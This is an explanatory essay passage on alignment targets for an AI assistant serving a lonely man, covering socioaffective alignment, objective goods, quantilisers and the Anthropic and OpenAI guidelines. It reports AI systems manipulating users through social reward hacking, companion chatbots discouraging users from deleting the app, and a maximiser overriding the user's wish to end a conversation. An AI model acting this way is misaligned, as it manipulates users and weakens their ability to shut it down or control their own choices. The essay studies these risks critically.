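A person who has lost agency might still feel free, so it is unclear who should judge whether he has lost it. Mitelut and colleagues describe evidence that the brain produces a feeling of control partly by comparing what it predicted with what happened, and they worry that an AI could learn to preserve the feeling while taking away the control. They conclude that AI systems, more than people, will have to evaluate the effects on agency. This would protect the person from a mistake he can't detect, but his own report of being free would no longer be enough to show that he is.

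Their simulations suggest that this mistake could be easy to make. Even a truthful AI that never coerced anyone could drastically change simulated people's goals, although its influence on their values was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They propose a hard limit on how far AI systems may influence values, similar to the influence budget.

### Meeting his needs over time

The lonely man's attachment to his assistant is part of the problem, because it affects both what he wants and how he judges it. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have to judge an AI system within the relationship it forms with its user. Kirk also led the month-long trials in which people grew attached to relationship-seeking chatbots.

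The paper defines social reward hacking as an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn the AI short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, more personal information or a better rating. Neither the AI nor the user has to intend this. If warmth keeps the user talking and training rewards long conversations, the AI can learn to be warm in whatever way makes it hardest for them to leave.

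Attachment can also make a system harder to switch off. AI safety researchers generally want people to be able to modify or shut down an AI system without the system resisting. Kirk and colleagues report that Replika's companion chatbots have discouraged users from deleting the app. Even if a system doesn't resist, its users may object. People have described heartbreak when companies changed their AI companions, and grief when companies closed the service.

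The paper suggests three basic psychological needs from research on motivation as a better target. Competence is the experience of mastering something, autonomy is making choices that are authentically one's own, and relatedness is a sense of belonging and connection to others. Constant conversation may give the man some relatedness, but he learns nothing from it about making friends, and it could gradually leave the assistant deciding how he spends his evenings. An assistant that aimed at all three needs might comfort him tonight, help him rehearse what to say at the choir and encourage him to go without it. It might even add deliberate friction, which the paper suggests as a way to keep people's abilities from weakening.

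A target that covers a long period discourages shortcuts that feel good now and do damage later. Loneliness often comes before a stronger attachment to AI, which could then reduce human company and make the loneliness worse. An assistant that considered only the user's current mood would miss this cycle.

However, the paper mostly identifies dilemmas without resolving them, including how to weigh present against future well-being, how to tell authentic change from undue influence, and how to balance AI companionship against human relationships. An optimiser would need answers to these, as well as measures of the three needs. If those measures came from the man's own reports, the assistant could make him feel competent, free and connected without changing anything else. In Kirk's trials, attachment grew without any measurable gain in social health, so a developer who tracked only feelings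 of closeness would have mistaken that growth for progress.

### Counting more than one good

The target could also include friendship directly. *Happiness* presents the objective goods theory as an alternative to maximising pleasure. On this theory, several things besides happiness, such as friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not he enjoys or wants them. Constant conversation provides little friendship or achievement.

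A list prevents an AI from ignoring every good but one, but the AI can still trade one good for another. Suppose friendship scores 1 with constant conversation and 6 with the choir, while pleasure scores 8 and 7 as before. If pleasure gets 80% of the weight, the choir scores higher, by 6.8 to 6.6. If it gets 90%, the conversation scores higher, by 7.3 to 6.9. Multiplying the scores would make it much harder to neglect a good entirely, since a single zero would make the total zero. But the assistant could still try to raise the friendship score by persuading whoever does the scoring that it counts as his friend.

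Another problem with a list is that he may not want what is on it. The textbook replies that autonomy plausibly belongs on the list, so an AI should rarely if ever conclude that imposing an experience on someone would improve his life. It then raises a problem for this reply. If nothing can be good for him unless he chooses it and it doesn't make him unhappy, then autonomy and happiness seem to largely determine what is good for him, and it isn't clear that the list still contains many independent goods.

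### Optimising less

All the proposals so far need someone to say what a good life involves, or at least which changes to a person are acceptable. Limited optimisation leaves a flawed goal in place but makes the AI pursue it less hard. This can help because the gap between a measure and what it is meant to measure tends to be widest at the extremes. The man's ratings are a reasonable guide to how his life is going when the choice is among ordinary evenings, but a poor guide to which is best of all the evenings a very capable AI could arrange.

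The simplest version is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough. If the assistant needed only a rating of 6.5, it could stop looking once it had thought of the choir. It would have no reason to search for anything more extreme, but also no reason to reject it. Constant conversation, rated 8, and a brain implant, rated 10, would also be good enough, so what he gets depends on which option the assistant considers first.

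The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful method, called a quantiliser. The AI starts with the actions people would ordinarily take in its position, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If people would take an action with probability p, the AI takes it with probability at most p/q. Suppose the assistant is choosing a plan for the coming year, and one friend in 10,000 would keep the man talking all evening, every evening. If q is one tenth, the assistant chooses this plan with probability at most 1 in 1,000, whereas a maximiser would certainly choose it. Among a million lonely users, up to about 1,000 would still get this plan.

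The quantiliser avoids constant conversation only because hardly anyone would adopt that plan, not because the plan is bad. It would be just as unlikely to choose a wonderful plan that nobody had thought of. Limited optimisation therefore weakens the pull towards extremes without specifying a better goal.

It can also reach an extreme through ordinary steps. Suppose the assistant chooses one evening at a time. Perhaps a fifth of friends would stay and talk to him tonight, and if staying gets the highest rating, it fills the whole top tenth. The assistant therefore talks to him tonight and, for the same reason, every evening after that. Choosing a year at a time avoids this, but a year is much harder to predict. Human friends also need to sleep and have other people to see, limits that do much to keep ordinary conduct harmless and that an AI doesn't share.

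Developers already use a related method when they penalise a language model for moving far from its behaviour before preference training. This makes it harder for the model to discover strange ways of earning approval, but it also preserves existing faults, such as the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found before preference training.

A filter can also restrain a flawed goal. *Happiness* describes an "artificial conscience", a separate model that estimates how good or bad each action would be for people. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system subtracts a penalty from the value of that action. This could stop an assistant from suggesting that a child touch a live plug. It probably wouldn't stop soothing conversations that each look pleasant and do harm only when repeated.

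### What do Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do?

Two of the largest AI developers have published documents on how they want their models to treat someone like the lonely man, and neither developer tells its models to maximise satisfaction.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. These include giving weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and avoiding flattery. Claude also shouldn't encourage excessive engagement, or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources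 of support.

Askell and colleagues say Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such friends because they add something to their lives, not out of compulsion. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude is supposed to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. By that standard, flattery and encouraging isolation are corrosive, and paternalism and moralising are disrespectful. Claude would therefore talk to the lonely man and take an interest in whether he was meeting people, without lecturing him.

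OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more emphasis on instructions. The October 2025 version forbids a model to adopt its own goals, such as raising OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. A model may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but must respect their final decision. It also mustn't intervene on its own. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must never contact the colleague itself. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't secretly write to the lonely man's brother.

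The October 2025 version also added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and includes loneliness as an example. It belongs to the highest level of rules, which neither users nor the developers of other products can override. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified which relationship-like interactions are appropriate for teenagers.

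These documents describe intentions, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always live up to theirs. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced early results on how well models followed the document across a broad range of scenarios, but such general results reveal little about dependence. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported that the version of GPT-5 it released in October 2025 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted, based on its own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. That behaviour includes noticing when someone treats ChatGPT as a main source of emotional support and encouraging contact with other people.

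This is a large relative improvement, but it doesn't show how often the model still fails. A reduction of 65% to 80% could mean a drop from 50% of responses to between 10% and 17.5%, or from 1% to between 0.2% and 0.35%. The figure also counts individual responses, so the lonely man could receive a good response every evening, each with a kind word about seeing other people, and still spend all his evenings with the assistant. A trial that followed users for months would be a much better test.

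### Is it paternalistic to aim at anything else?

The best argument for satisfaction as a target is that it lets people judge their own lives. The lonely man who says he is happier may be shy or grieving, or may have tried three choirs already, and he knows this better than any designer. The alternatives replace his judgement with an imagined wiser self, a limit on how much he may change, or a list of goods he didn't write. He can contradict an assistant that misjudges how happy he is much more easily than one that claims to know what he would want if he were wiser.

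Scale makes this worry more serious. A friend who keeps recommending choirs is mildly annoying, but an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could push them all towards the same idea of a good life. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, since the company would then have to judge morality very broadly. Of the proposals above, agency preservation is the most open to this objection. Mitelut and colleagues even suggest that AI systems that chose people's goals for them might be safer, and better for human well-being, than systems that pursue the goals people intend.

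Some evidence also supports the man's side. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which users said that AI companions relieved their loneliness and, in some cases, helped prevent suicide. The month-long trials found neither lasting harm nor lasting benefit, on average, from friendlier chatbots.

But maximising a person's satisfaction can conflict with respecting his judgement. Suppose the man asks his assistant at seven o'clock to stop talking at nine so that he can ring his brother. At nine he is enjoying himself and would rate the evening higher if they carried on. An assistant that respected his judgement would stop, but one that maximised his rating would find a reason to continue. *Happiness* points out that people often make choices that leave them less happy than they could be, such as procrastinating or drinking too much. A satisfaction maximiser could use that fact to override almost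 any decision he made in order to make him feel better, and in that sense it is paternalistic too.

The objection is also much weaker against limits on an AI's behaviour than against a theory of what is good for him. If the assistant mustn't make him feel guilty for leaving, or confirm his false belief that his colleagues dislike him, he is still free to spend every evening with it. Such rules leave more of the decision to him, because they restrict how the assistant can make it for him. He could also set some of the terms himself, by asking it to remind him about the choir or to end every conversation at nine.

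The case is hardest if he understands the risks, has tried the choir and still wants the constant conversation. Anthropic's standard, which accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, seems to permit this, and OpenAI's models would have to respect his decision after some polite pushback. It would still be unclear whether he reached this view independently, since the assistant has been his main company for months. He could spend a few weeks without it and then decide. If he still chose constant conversation, an assistant could refuse him only by relying on a view of the good life that he doesn't share.
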